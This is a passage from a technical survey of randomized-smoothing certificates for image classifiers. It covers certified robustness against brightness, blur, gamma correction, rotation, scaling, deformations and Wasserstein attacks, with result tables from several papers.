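| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 42.6% |
| Brightness ±40%, contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| Blur up to 16 | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| Translation up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | 86.0% | 4.2% |
| All four: blur 1, 5 pixels, ±10% | 58.2% | 67.8% | 5.6% |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
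| Brightness ±40%, contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| All four: blur 10, 10 pixels, ±20% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |

On ImageNet, smoothing over brightness gave a clean accuracy of 72.2%, only two points below the ordinary network, since a random brightness shift leaves the content easy to recognise. Blur destroys detail, and smoothing over it with exponential noise of mean 10 gave a clean accuracy of only 59.2%.

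The noise has to be large enough for the attack. With translation noise of 20 pixels, even a unanimous vote certifies a shift of only 76 pixels, so no ImageNet image could be certified at 100 pixels. Raising the noise to 30 pixels gave the 50.0% in the table, and 40 pixels gave 55.4%. For blur up to 36, noise with mean 5 requires a vote share above 99.96%, and no image was certified. With mean 10, the required share falls to 98.6%.

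To cover all four transformations together, the system draws Gaussian noise for brightness, contrast and translation, and exponential noise for blur. The certificate multiplies the other labels' vote share by the blur factor, then applies the Gaussian shift. For example, consider only blur and brightness, where label A has a vote share of 0.95, the blur noise has mean 10 and the brightness noise has standard deviation 0.4. An attack with blur variance 10 can raise the other labels' share from 0.05 to 0.136, leaving A with 0.864. Adding a brightness shift of 0.2, half a standard deviation, can lower A's share to 0.73. The blur attack alone could lower it only to 0.86, and the brightness attack alone only to 0.87.

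The networks trained for all four transformations were also more accurate than ordinary ones on corruptions they had no certificate for, such as simulated fog, snow and frost. At the highest severity, their accuracy was 67.4% on CIFAR-10, versus 53.9% for an ordinary network, and 21.9% on ImageNet, versus 18.3%. AugMix, a training method designed for such corruptions, reached 65.6% on CIFAR-10 and 25.7% on ImageNet.

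### Parameters that multiply

Gamma correction, a common way to brighten or darken an image, raises every pixel value to a power γ. Applying it twice multiplies the powers, since (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ). Volume changes to a recording also multiply. As with contrast, taking logarithms makes these parameters additive, and any of the usual noise distributions then works.

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, instead draw the power itself from a Rayleigh distribution, which produces only positive numbers. Its density at z is proportional to z·exp(−z²/(2s²)), so a random power exceeds c with probability exp(−c²/(2s²)). An attack with factor γ stretches the noise by γ, which raises that probability to the power 1/γ². If γ is above 1, the worst case has all the other labels in the upper tail, where they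 grow from 1 − p_A to (1 − p_A)^(1/γ²). If γ is below 1, the worst case has A in the upper tail, and its share drops to p_A^(1/γ²). Setting each to one half gives the certified range

√(log p_A / log ½) < γ < √(log(1 − p_A) / log ½).

At a vote share of 0.9, Rayleigh noise covers every γ from 0.39 to 1.82. Gaussian noise on the logarithm of the power, with the same spread on that scale, covers 0.44 to 2.27. Rayleigh noise therefore protects more against brightening and less against darkening. On CIFAR-10, Muravev and Petiushko likewise found that Rayleigh noise certified more images than Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise on the logarithm for small γ, but not for large γ.

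Inverting the noise shifts the advantage to large γ, but the gains there were smaller. A power of 10 turns mid-grey, 0.5, into 0.001, while a power of 0.1 turns it into 0.93. Large powers push different images toward the same black picture, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. The Rayleigh distribution also has no adjustable noise level, because Muravev and Petiushko fix s so that the median power is 1, which leaves the image unchanged.

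With 1,000 samples per image, they certified 81% of CIFAR-10 images for every γ from 0.154 to 2.44, and 63% of ImageNet images for every γ from 0.1 to 2.68. In their CIFAR-10 attacks, a network trained on gamma-corrected images was about as robust without smoothing as with it. Most of the robustness came from the training, and smoothing made it possible to certify that robustness.

### Clipping and rounding

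All these figures assume that the attacked image reaches the classifier as exact real numbers. An image file can't store a value above 1. If an attacker brightens a pixel from 0.9 by 0.3, the file stores 1.0, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. The composition condition fails, so the proof no longer applies. Li and colleagues consider brightness and contrast changes without clipping, so their certificates do not cover an overexposed image saved in an ordinary format.

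Gamma correction keeps every value between 0 and 1, but rounding still breaks the condition. With γ = 1.33, the 8-bit levels 9 and 10 both become 3, and no later correction can separate them. Brightness shifts without clipping avoid this problem, because rounding a shifted 8-bit image only changes the shift to a whole number of levels.

Muravev and Petiushko repair the certificate with a method from Fischer and colleagues, which smooths twice. They estimate the L2 distance between the rounded image and the image the condition requires. On CIFAR-10, that distance was at most 0.18 in 90% of cases for γ between 0.86 and 1.15, and 0.22 for γ between 0.71 and 1.33. Gaussian pixel noise with σ = 0.25 makes the base classifier's label stable within that distance. The outer vote then runs over random powers, and each of its votes is the result of an inner vote over noisy copies.

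The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply, to 33% for the narrow range and 20% for the wide one, with a permitted failure rate of 1% at each step. At 0.1%, it was 18% and 13%. Part of the drop comes from the small outer vote, which uses only 40 random powers. With 50 pixel-noise copies for each power, an image already takes 2,000 runs. At the 0.1% failure rate, even a unanimous vote of 40 proves only that the true share is above 0.84. Subtracting 0.11 for possible errors in the inner step leaves 0.73, which covers γ from 0.67 to 1.37, barely more than the wide range.

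The distance estimate also comes from training images. It holds for 90% of random pairs of an image and a power, so the 0.11 is right on average, but for an unusual image the rounding error could exceed the limit far more often.

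## Rotation, scaling and general deformations

Rotating an image moves its pixels to positions between the points of the pixel grid. To fill each pixel of the rotated image, a program finds the corresponding position in the original and averages the four nearest pixels, weighted by closeness. This resampling, called bilinear interpolation, blurs the image slightly. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives a different result from rotating by 15 degrees once, because it blurs the image twice.

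Moving a row of five pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and another half-pixel move gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single move of one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The difference between the two final rows is the interpolation error, which has an L2 norm of 0.61 here. Rotation also pushes the corners of the image out of the frame, and rotating it back can't restore them. Scaling has the same problems.

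The exact certificate for brightness works only if applying two transformations in a row is equivalent to applying one of the same type, so it fails for rotation and scaling. The two main workarounds add Gaussian noise to the pixels, because an ordinary L2 certificate covers any small pixel difference, whatever its cause.

### Voting over angles without a proof

The simplest defence votes over random rotations and ignores the interpolation error. Fischer and colleagues tested it on ordinary networks without extra training, using 1,000 random angles per vote. They attacked each image with the most effective of 100 random rotations within 30 degrees.

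| | Clean, no vote | Attacked, no vote | Attacked, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 56% | 76% |

The vote recovered most of the lost accuracy, but these results are not certificates. The attack was also designed to find angles that fool the single network, so an attack targeting the vote might be more effective.

### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

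To get a certificate, Fischer and colleagues smooth twice, the method that Muravev and Petiushko later borrowed for rounding errors in gamma correction.

1. Agree on a range of attack angles, and find a number E that the interpolation error almost never exceeds when the system rotates the attacked image by a random angle.
2. Build an inner classifier that votes over copies with Gaussian pixel noise. Where its certified L2 radius exceeds E, it gives the same label to the image rotated in two steps and in one.
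3. Rotate the input by many random angles, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and let the inner classifier label each result.
4. Subtract from A's vote share the probability ρ that the error exceeds E. The certified angle is then σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ), where σ is the noise on the angle.

For rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues used E = 0.55, pixel noise of 0.3 and angle noise of 30 degrees. The inner classifier therefore needs a vote share above 0.967, since 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.967) is 0.55. If A wins on 90% of the random angles and ρ is 0.001, the formula gives a radius of 38 degrees. The certificate is still limited to 30 degrees, because E covers only attacks up to that angle.

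Each angle takes 15,000 noisy copies, so 50 angles take at least 750,000 runs of the network. With only 50 angles, certifying 30 degrees requires the inner classifier to succeed on at least 49 of them. Using 200 angles raised certified accuracy at 30 degrees from 19% to 25%, but also raised the time per image from 90 to 351 seconds.

Two preprocessing steps reduce E. Blacking out everything outside a central circle removes the areas where rotation loses information, and blurring the image slightly removes the fine detail that resampling distorts most. Neither step affects the proof if the system applies it to every image.

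### What each error bound guarantees

The error depends on the clean image, but a deployed system receives only the attacked one. Fischer and colleagues offer three ways to bound the error, each with a different guarantee. All three must cover every attack angle in the range, so they use interval analysis, which computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a small interval of angles and bounds the error from those values.

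One option is to pick a single E from the training images and then measure how often it is large enough on a sample of images. If E works for 99% of images, a certificate is valid for a new image from the same source with probability 99%. The system can certify images that an attacker has already rotated. In a test on 100 attacked MNIST digits, it classified 91 correctly and certified that their labels matched those of the originals. The guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses only the angle. An attacker who also chooses the image could pick one with unusually fine detail, for which E is too small.

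On ImageNet with E = 0.95, the bound covered at least 75% of images, and certified accuracy at 30 degrees was 12%. Raising E to 1.35 increased coverage to 99% but halved certified accuracy to 6%.

Another option is to compute E separately for each test image from its clean version. This gives smaller bounds, averaging 0.34 on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.55. The certified accuracy then estimates how often the system will resist attacks on future images, but the system cannot certify an individual image it receives, since it doesn't have the clean version.

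The strongest option bounds the interpolation error for each input using only the attacked image. The program first works out which original images could have produced it. Suppose an attacked pixel has the value 0.9 and one original pixel had half the weight in the average that produced it. Pixel values are at most 1, so the other pixels contributed at most 0.5 and that original pixel was at least 0.8. Combining such limits from all the attacked pixels gives a range for every original pixel, and repeating the calculation with those ranges narrows them. The program then bounds the interpolation error for every original image within the ranges.

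Fischer and colleagues report this version only on MNIST. For attacks of up to 10 degrees, the system labelled 82% of attacked digits correctly and certified 81%. For shifts of up to one pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%. The ranges can be wide enough to make the bound on the error too large to be useful.

Interval analysis took too long on the large ImageNet images, so Fischer and colleagues replaced it with the largest error over 10 random attack angles. Their ImageNet certificates therefore formally hold only against random attacks. The figures here include a correction they made for an implementation bug after the conference version of their paper.

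### Sampling the angles in TSS

In the other main fix, by Li and colleagues, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise only to the pixels, not to the angle, and rotations appear only in the certificate.

1. Rotate the clean image by many evenly spaced angles across the attack range.
2. Bound the L2 distance from the image at any angle in the range to the image at the nearest sampled angle. Call the bound M.
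3. Certify each sampled image against L2 changes.
4. If all the sampled images have the same label and every certified radius is larger than M, the label is the same at every angle in the range.

No image is rotated twice in this argument, so the interpolation error defined above does not arise, although Li and colleagues use the same term for the distance in step 2. Their method has an advantage because M shrinks as the program samples more angles, whereas the error E is fixed by the image and the resampling.

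Proving M is the hard part because the image could change more than expected between two samples. Li and colleagues rotate the image to a second, finer set of angles and, at each one, measure the squared distance to the nearest sampled image. They also derive a limit L on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. For rotation, L depends on each pixel's distance from the centre and on the brightness and contrast of the pixels it passes over. Between two neighbouring fine angles, the squared distance is at most the average of the two measurements plus L times the spacing.

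Suppose the program covers −10 to 10 degrees with 556 sampled angles, about 0.036 degrees apart, and places 200 fine angles between each neighbouring pair, 0.00018 degrees apart. If the largest average of two neighbouring measurements is 0.001 and L is 20 per degree, the squared distance is at most 0.001 + 0.0036 = 0.0046, so M is 0.068. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25, a label is safe across the range if its vote share exceeds 0.61 at every sampled angle.

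Most of this M comes from the allowance for what happens between the fine angles. Adding fine angles reduces this allowance with little computation, because they require only image rotations, while each of the 556 sampled angles requires a vote by the network. Computing M for 556 sampled angles with 200 fine angles each took less than 2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. M doesn't depend on the network, so it can be reused for other models.

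The program also saves computation on the votes. It stops drawing noisy copies at an angle as soon as the radius is provably above M, and it abandons the image if any angle fails. If the test at each angle is valid, the chance of a false certificate does not grow with the number of angles, because a false certificate requires the test to go wrong at every angle where the true radius is too small.

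Rotating an image fills its corners with new pixels, which can change abruptly with the angle. Li and colleagues therefore black out everything outside the largest centred circle, about a fifth of a square image.

The TSS guarantee requires the certificate to be computed from the clean image. If the system receives an image already rotated by 10 degrees and certifies it for every rotation within 30 degrees, the certificate covers rotating the image back, but this produces a blurred version of the original. The original itself is covered only if the L2 radius is also large enough to include the interpolation error. TSS therefore offers the same kind of guarantee as the per-image bounds that Fischer and colleagues compute from clean test images.

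### How TSS performed

Li and colleagues measured the same three accuracies for rotation and scaling as for brightness and blur, on the same test images.

| | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Rotation within 10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Rotation within 30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
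| Rotation within 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing improved accuracy under attack, by a wide margin for large rotations. On ImageNet, it made almost no difference for rotation, and for scaling the ordinary network was 13 points more accurate. A better attack might lower the ordinary network's accuracy, since it has no guarantee, but someone worried only about known attacks gains nothing from smoothing on ImageNet. The pixel noise needed for the certificate probably causes the loss by destroying detail that ImageNet classification depends on.

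Li and colleagues also certified combinations of changes, since an attacker might not rotate the picture precisely. For rotation within 30 degrees combined with brightness shifts of up to 20% and an arbitrary pixel change with an L2 size of up to 0.05, certified accuracy was 55.2% on CIFAR-10 and 26.6% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is less than four points below the one for rotation alone. These combinations are easy to add because the certificate already uses an L2 radius, and the extra pixel change takes up part of it.

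### Replacing the transformation with a network

TSS needs a formula for how fast the image changes, which Li and colleagues derived by hand for rotation and for scaling. Zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation have no convenient formula, so *GSmooth* trains a surrogate network to approximate the transformation and derives the certificate from the surrogate's structure.

The surrogate has three parts. The first turns the transformation parameter into a list of numbers, the second turns the image into a list of the same length, and the third turns the sum of the two lists into the transformed picture. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise in two places, with standard deviation σ₁ on the parameter and σ₂ on the summed list. With p_B set to 1 − p_A, the certified radius for the parameter is

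R = Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1/σ₁² + K²/σ₂²).

K measures how far the surrogate is from a transformation that composes exactly. Changing the parameter moves the first list, and transforming the image beforehand moves the second. If both moved the sum in the same way, K would be zero and the formula would reduce to the usual σ₁·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.2, K = 0.3 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 0.51, compared with 0.64 when K = 0. More noise on the summed list makes this reduction smaller but also makes the image harder to recognise.

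This certificate covers the surrogate. If the surrogate's output is always within an L2 distance ε of the real transformation's output, the radius for the real transformation is at least 1 − Cε times the surrogate's, where C depends on the slopes of the surrogate. According to the paper, this loss is negligible in practice. But the bound ε must hold for every parameter the attacker can choose. In TSS, the limit on the rate of change follows from the formula for rotation, while ε describes the error of a trained network, and measuring that error at sampled parameters doesn't prove a bound on it between them.

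*GSmooth* reports the following results on CIFAR-10. Each blur or pixelation has its own scale, so the rows can't be compared with one another.

| | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur, up to 10 | 39.7% | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| Defocus blur, up to 5 | 25.0% | 25.5% | 16.6% |
| Pixelation, up to 0.5 | 45.3% | 49.2% | 38.2% |

None of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify these transformations. For rotation and scaling, *GSmooth* did slightly worse than TSS, which the paper attributes to the more careful hand-derived bound in TSS. The experiments stop at CIFAR-100 and include no ImageNet-sized images. For zoom blur, uniform noise on the parameter certified more images at small radii, and exponential noise certified more at large radii. The radius formulas for simple blur show the same pattern.

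### Smoothing over the coordinates

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the positions of the pixels instead of their values. It represents a deformation as a field of arrows, one per pixel, that give the point from which to read each new value. One version of the method adds independent noise to every arrow and certifies every deformation whose field has a small enough L1 or L2 norm, including deformations that bend only part of the image.

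The limit on the total size is severe. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across a CIFAR-10 image, rotating it by 10 degrees produces pixel displacements with a total L2 norm of about 4.6. Certifying this rotation at a vote share of 0.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.6 on each coordinate, nearly twice the width of the image. Alfarra and colleagues note that this version may be limited to deformations too small to see.

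The other version adds noise only to the few parameters that describe the deformation. Rotation and scaling each have one, and a general affine map, which can also shear and shift, has six. For smooth bending, Alfarra and colleagues build the pixel displacements from a few low-frequency waves. A k by k set of waves has 2k² parameters. The usual formulas then give the certified radius in terms of these parameters. For example, if the noise is uniform up to 15 degrees either way and the vote share is 0.9, the certificate covers rotations of up to 12 degrees.

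The threat model makes this simple formula possible. The attacker sets the angle, the system adds its random angle, and the program resamples the original image once with the sum. No image is rotated twice, so there is no interpolation error to bound. The guarantee therefore assumes that the system can resample the original image, as it could if the attacker only changed a setting in a simulator. It doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the image and sends the resulting file. For this reason, Alfarra and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with those of Fischer and colleagues or Li and colleagues.

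The next table lists the certified accuracies. DeepG is a deterministic verifier from 2019 that passes linear bounds on the rotated pixels through small networks. Its figures come from the comparison by Li and colleagues.

| | Rotation, CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ImageNet | Scaling by up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG (2019) | 62.5% at 10°, 10.6% at 30° | – | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fischer and colleagues (2020), bound per test image | 37% at 10°, 22% at 30° | 16% at 30°, random attacks only | – |
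| TSS (2020) | 70.6% at 10°, 63.6% at 30° | 30.4% at 30° | 58.8% on CIFAR-10, 26.4% on ImageNet |
| *GSmooth* (2022) | 65.6% at 10° | – | 54.3% on CIFAR-10 |
| *DeformRS* (2021), attacker sets only the parameter | 91.8% at 10° | 39% at 10° | – |

The methods were also tested with different networks. *GSmooth* used a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, while Alfarra and colleagues used an 18-layer one on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. The gap between TSS and the method of Fischer and colleagues is too wide for differences in networks to matter much. On CIFAR-10, an inner classifier that must tolerate an average error of 0.34 has a much harder task than one that must tolerate only the small difference between neighbouring angles.

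### New viewpoints and three-dimensional data

Moving the camera around an object is harder to certify than rotating a flat image, because the new view shows surfaces that the original image doesn't contain. The defender needs a three-dimensional model of the scene, or a network that generates the missing parts. With a trusted model, the TSS argument could in principle still work, since it requires only a bound on how much the image changes between sampled viewpoints. But the number of samples grows quickly with each added viewing parameter, and a grid with 556 steps for each of three parameters has 172 million points.

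Point clouds, the lists of three-dimensional coordinates that laser scanners produce, have no pixel grid, so rotating every point by 10 degrees and then by 5 about the same axis is the same as rotating by 15, apart from rounding. The exact certificate therefore applies to the angle. Angles don't add up this way for rotations about different axes, and the certificate doesn't cover a scanner that moves to a new position and records different points.

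*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies radar images of ground vehicles by voting over generated viewpoints, but offers no certificate. A vehicle's appearance in these images depends strongly on the direction of the radar. A diffusion-based generator produces views from random directions from the input image, and a classifier votes on them. On clean images, voting over ten views raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.7%. Under the strongest setting of PGD, a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, accuracy was 0% for the undefended classifier and 94.2% with voting. Under an attack that adds three false radar reflections, it was 30.5% for the undefended classifier and 85.6% with voting.

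These attacks targeted the classifier without the generator in front of it. Brignac and colleagues leave attacks on the complete defence to future work, so the figures may overstate its robustness. A certificate would need a limit on how much a small change to the input can alter the generated views, and they don't derive one. Their comparison with Gaussian smoothing is also weak. Noise of only 0.01 cut that method's clean accuracy to 28.9%, which suggests that the classifier wasn't trained on noisy images.

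*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studies geometric changes to the inputs of image classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the label from them, but its certificates do not cover those changes. They cover limited changes to the network's internal features, measured in L2, and a limited number of flipped concepts. Converting either limit into an angle or a scale would require a bound on how far a rotation or scaling moves the features.

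## Wasserstein attacks: noise on the flow of pixel mass

Moving a thin white line one pixel to the right on a black background changes two columns of pixels by the full range. This is a large change in L1, L2 and L-infinity, but the brightness has moved only one pixel. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed limiting the attacker by how far the brightness moves.

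Dividing every pixel value by the sum of all the values turns the image into one unit of mass spread over the pixels. The attacker may move mass from pixel to pixel, and each move is measured by the amount of mass multiplied by the distance it travels. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest total of these products over all ways of turning one image into the other.

In a row of four pixels with masses 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, moving 0.1 from the second pixel to the fourth gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The Wasserstein distance between the two rows is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the L1 distance is also 0.2. In a longer row, moving the same 0.1 by ten pixels would leave the L1 distance at 0.2 but raise the Wasserstein distance to 1.

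Within a radius of 0.1, which allows moving 10% of the mass by one pixel, Wong and colleagues cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. They also explain why the usual deterministic certificates, which pass a range of possible values for each pixel through the network, fail here. If a digit has 100 white pixels, each holds 1% of the mass, so a budget of 0.01 can empty any one of them that has a black neighbour. The range for nearly every pixel then runs from black to white, and the bounds become useless.

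The definition also ignores differences in overall brightness, because it divides each image by the sum of its pixels. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30, a change of distance zero under this definition. A network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks then mislabelled 86% of the images. Hu and colleagues therefore also require the attacked image to keep the original total brightness and stay within the valid pixel range.

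### Describing a change by its flow

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, gave what they believe is the first certified defence against these attacks. It converts the Wasserstein distance into an L1 distance between flows, so an existing L1 certificate applies.

1. For every pair of adjacent pixels, horizontal or vertical, record the net mass that crosses from one to the other, with a minus sign if it goes up or left. A 28 by 28 image has 1,512 such pairs, and the list of 1,512 numbers is a flow.
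2. Add independent Laplace noise to every number in the flow, starting from a flow of zero, and move mass between the pixels accordingly.
3. Let the base classifier label many such copies, and take the usual vote.
4. Apply an L1 certificate to the flow.

The certificate works because the smallest L1 size of any flow between two images equals their 1-Wasserstein distance, if the distance between pixels is the number of steps along rows and columns. Any way of moving the mass gives a flow, because when each piece takes a shortest path, each step adds the amount moved to the flow between two neighbouring pixels. The size of this flow is at most the sum of mass times distance over all the pieces, and it is less if pieces travelling in opposite directions cancel. Conversely, a flow of size s rearranges the mass one step at a time, and its sum of mass times distance is s. The smallest flow size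 and the smallest such sum are therefore equal. Levine and Feizi base their proof on an equivalent result that Ling and Okada published in 2007.

In the four-pixel example, no mass crosses the boundary between the first two pixels, and 0.1 crosses each of the other two. The L1 norm of the flow is 0.2, which equals the Wasserstein distance.

Applying one flow after another has the same effect as applying their sum, so the attack only moves the centre of the noise, as with brightness shifts. An attack of Wasserstein distance r moves the centre by an L1 distance of r, so the Laplace certificate applies.

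In two dimensions, many flows can turn one image into another, because mass can go around a pixel on either side. The proof still holds because it requires only one flow of the right size. The noise can push pixel values below zero, which is allowed because the base classifier can be any function.

Moving mass one pixel right and one pixel down takes two steps, but Wong and colleagues measure straight-line distance, which is about 1.41. A given straight-line budget therefore allows a flow up to √2 times as large as the budget, so Levine and Feizi divide their radius by √2. For colour images, they add noise to each channel separately because the attack doesn't move mass between channels.

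### Noise at the edge of a region

An L1 certificate for pixel noise also covers Wasserstein attacks. Moving mass m from one pixel to another changes each pixel by m and contributes at least m to the Wasserstein distance, so the L1 change is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. Laplace noise on the pixels therefore certifies a Wasserstein radius half as large as its L1 radius. With the same votes, flow noise certifies √2 times that Wasserstein radius, even after the correction for straight-line distance.

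Flow noise is also easier for the base classifier to handle. Suppose the classifier recognises a digit partly by the total brightness of a k by k block of pixels. Independent noise of variance σ² on each pixel adds k² separate errors to that total, giving it a noise variance of k²σ². Under flow noise, mass exchanged between two pixels inside the block leaves the total unchanged, so only the 4k pairs that straddle the block's edge contribute, and the variance is 4kσ².

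The total mass of a 10 by 10 block has a standard deviation of 10σ with pixel noise and 6.3σ with flow noise. The two are equal for a 4 by 4 block, and for smaller blocks flow noise gives the larger standard deviation. A pixel that is not on the image border exchanges mass with four neighbours, so its standard deviation is 2σ with flow noise and σ with pixel noise. Flow noise therefore helps a network that relies on regions rather than on fine detail.

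Levine and Feizi compared the two on MNIST, using 10,000 noisy copies per certificate at 95% confidence. The noise level σ is a standard deviation in units of the image's total mass.

| σ | Accuracy, flow noise | Median radius | Accuracy, pixel noise | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
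| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

At σ = 0.01, the base classifier labelled 95.0% of single copies correctly with flow noise and 89.3% with pixel noise. The best median radius with flow noise is 2.1 times the best with pixel noise, more than the factor of √2 that the formulas alone would give.

Even so, a radius of 0.0132 lets the attacker move only 1.3% of the mass by one pixel. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, about 76 times the radius. Hu and colleagues measured the average distance for common changes to MNIST digits, and the smallest they list is 0.3, for a slight blur. The certificates therefore don't cover the translations and rotations that motivated the Wasserstein distance.

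On CIFAR-10 the best median radius was 0.000223, with an accuracy of 77.6%. Much of the drop from MNIST comes from the units, because the radius is a fraction of the sum of the image's pixel values. The values of a typical MNIST digit add up to about 100, so a radius of 0.0132 allows the attacker to move 1.3 white pixels' worth of brightness by one pixel. The 3,072 values of a colour image of medium brightness add up to about 1,536, so the CIFAR-10 radius covers only about a third of one channel value at full intensity. Measured in brightness, the MNIST radius is about 4 times the CIFAR-10 radius, rather than 60 times.

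### A larger radius from the same votes

Levine and Feizi use Lecuyer and colleagues' older, privacy-based bound for Laplace noise rather than the tight one. At a vote share of 0.99, the older bound certifies an L1 radius of 2.30b on the flow and the tight one 3.91b, where b = σ/√2 is the scale of the noise. The flow argument doesn't depend on which bound is used, so the tight one can replace the older one.

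The published radii are enough to calculate the gain from the tight bound without running the network again. A median radius of 0.0132 at σ = 0.01 corresponds to a vote share of about 0.995, for which the tight bound gives a radius of 0.023. The CIFAR-10 radius grows from 0.00022 to about 0.00038.

Any other additive noise with an L1 certificate, including uniform noise, would also work on the flow. At a vote share of 0.995 and equal variance, the uniform radius is only about half the Laplace radius, so uniform noise would help only if the network stayed accurate under much more of it. Splitting noise doesn't work here, because it rounds known values and an image has no unique flow to round.

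Splitting noise on the pixels is nevertheless competitive with flow noise on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi later used it to certify 51.3% of the test images at an L1 radius of 2.0, which covers moving one pixel's full brightness in one color channel to a neighboring pixel. Even for an all-white image, that is 1/3,072 of the mass, or a Wasserstein radius of 0.00033. At medium brightness it is 0.00065. More than half the images thus have a radius above the published 0.00022 for flow noise, and for images of medium brightness it also exceeds the tightened 0.00038. The two experiments used different networks, and the splitting certificate assumes 8-bit images, so this doesn't settle which noise is better, but it does show that flow noise isn't needed to match the published CIFAR-10 figure.

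### How far the certificates are from real attacks

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifier with the method of Wong and colleagues, adapted so that each step averaged the network's response over 128 noisy copies. On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack succeeded was about two orders of magnitude larger than the median certified radius. For small attacks, the smoothed classifier was more accurate than all the practical defences in the comparison. A network trained on Wasserstein attacks was more robust to large ones, and on CIFAR-10 it was more robust than the smoothed classifier.

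Part of that gap exists because the attack was weak. After each step, an attack has to bring the altered image back within the allowed radius, and Wong and colleagues did this only approximately. Hu and colleagues found that the resulting images were often less than half the allowed distance from the original. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this step with an exact calculation. On the same kind of CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 0.005, accuracy was 65.6% under the older attack, even after tuning, and 3.4% under the new one.

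Hu and colleagues' stronger attack had a similar effect on the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained for robustness. At a radius of about 0.26, the network's accuracy was 91% under the old attack and 8% under the new one. Both groups mainly tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so we can't tell from their results how much of the smoothed classifier's apparent robustness would survive a stronger attack. The certified radii hold against any attack that only moves pixel mass. They cover dimming only if the system rescales every input to the same total mass before adding noise.

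### Heartbeats

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, applied the same threat model to electrocardiograms. Mass moves along the time axis, so a heartbeat that arrives slightly early is close to the original even if the two curves differ a lot at each instant. In one dimension, only one flow connects two signals, and it equals the difference between their running totals, so the Wasserstein distance can be computed without optimization. The √2 correction is also unnecessary because there are no diagonals.

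Wang and colleagues' attack first limits the largest change at any time step and then limits the Wasserstein distance. It fooled the classifiers on up to 100% of the signals in one dataset, and up to 62% and 74% in two others. Wasserstein smoothing recovered some accuracy on signals that had already fooled an undefended classifier, but little once the attack size passed 0.06. They conclude that the defence had limited success and that time series need a defence designed for them.

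Wang and colleagues' certified accuracies are doubtful at the larger radii. At σ = 0.01, the curves stop falling beyond a radius of 0.1. The calculation averages 100 noisy copies, and they describe no confidence bound. Even if all 100 copies agree, this shows with 95% confidence only that p_A is above 0.97, which certifies a radius of at most about 0.03 at this σ with the tight Laplace bound.

### Certifying accuracy when the data shift

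Wasserstein distance is also used in this field to measure the movement of whole images rather than pixel brightness. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, treat the data as a distribution over images and ask how far a model's accuracy can fall when that distribution changes. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change over all ways of matching each original image with a changed one that has the same correct label. An attacker can change some images a lot and others not at all, as long as the average stays within ε.

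The model draws a single noisy copy of each input and returns the base classifier's label for it, without a vote. The guarantee comes from the overlap bound Δ. Let ψ(r) be an upper limit on Δ for a change of size r. An image that moves by r can lose at most ψ(r) of its chance of a correct label. If ψ is concave, the average loss is largest when every image moves by the same amount, so

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before − ψ(ε).

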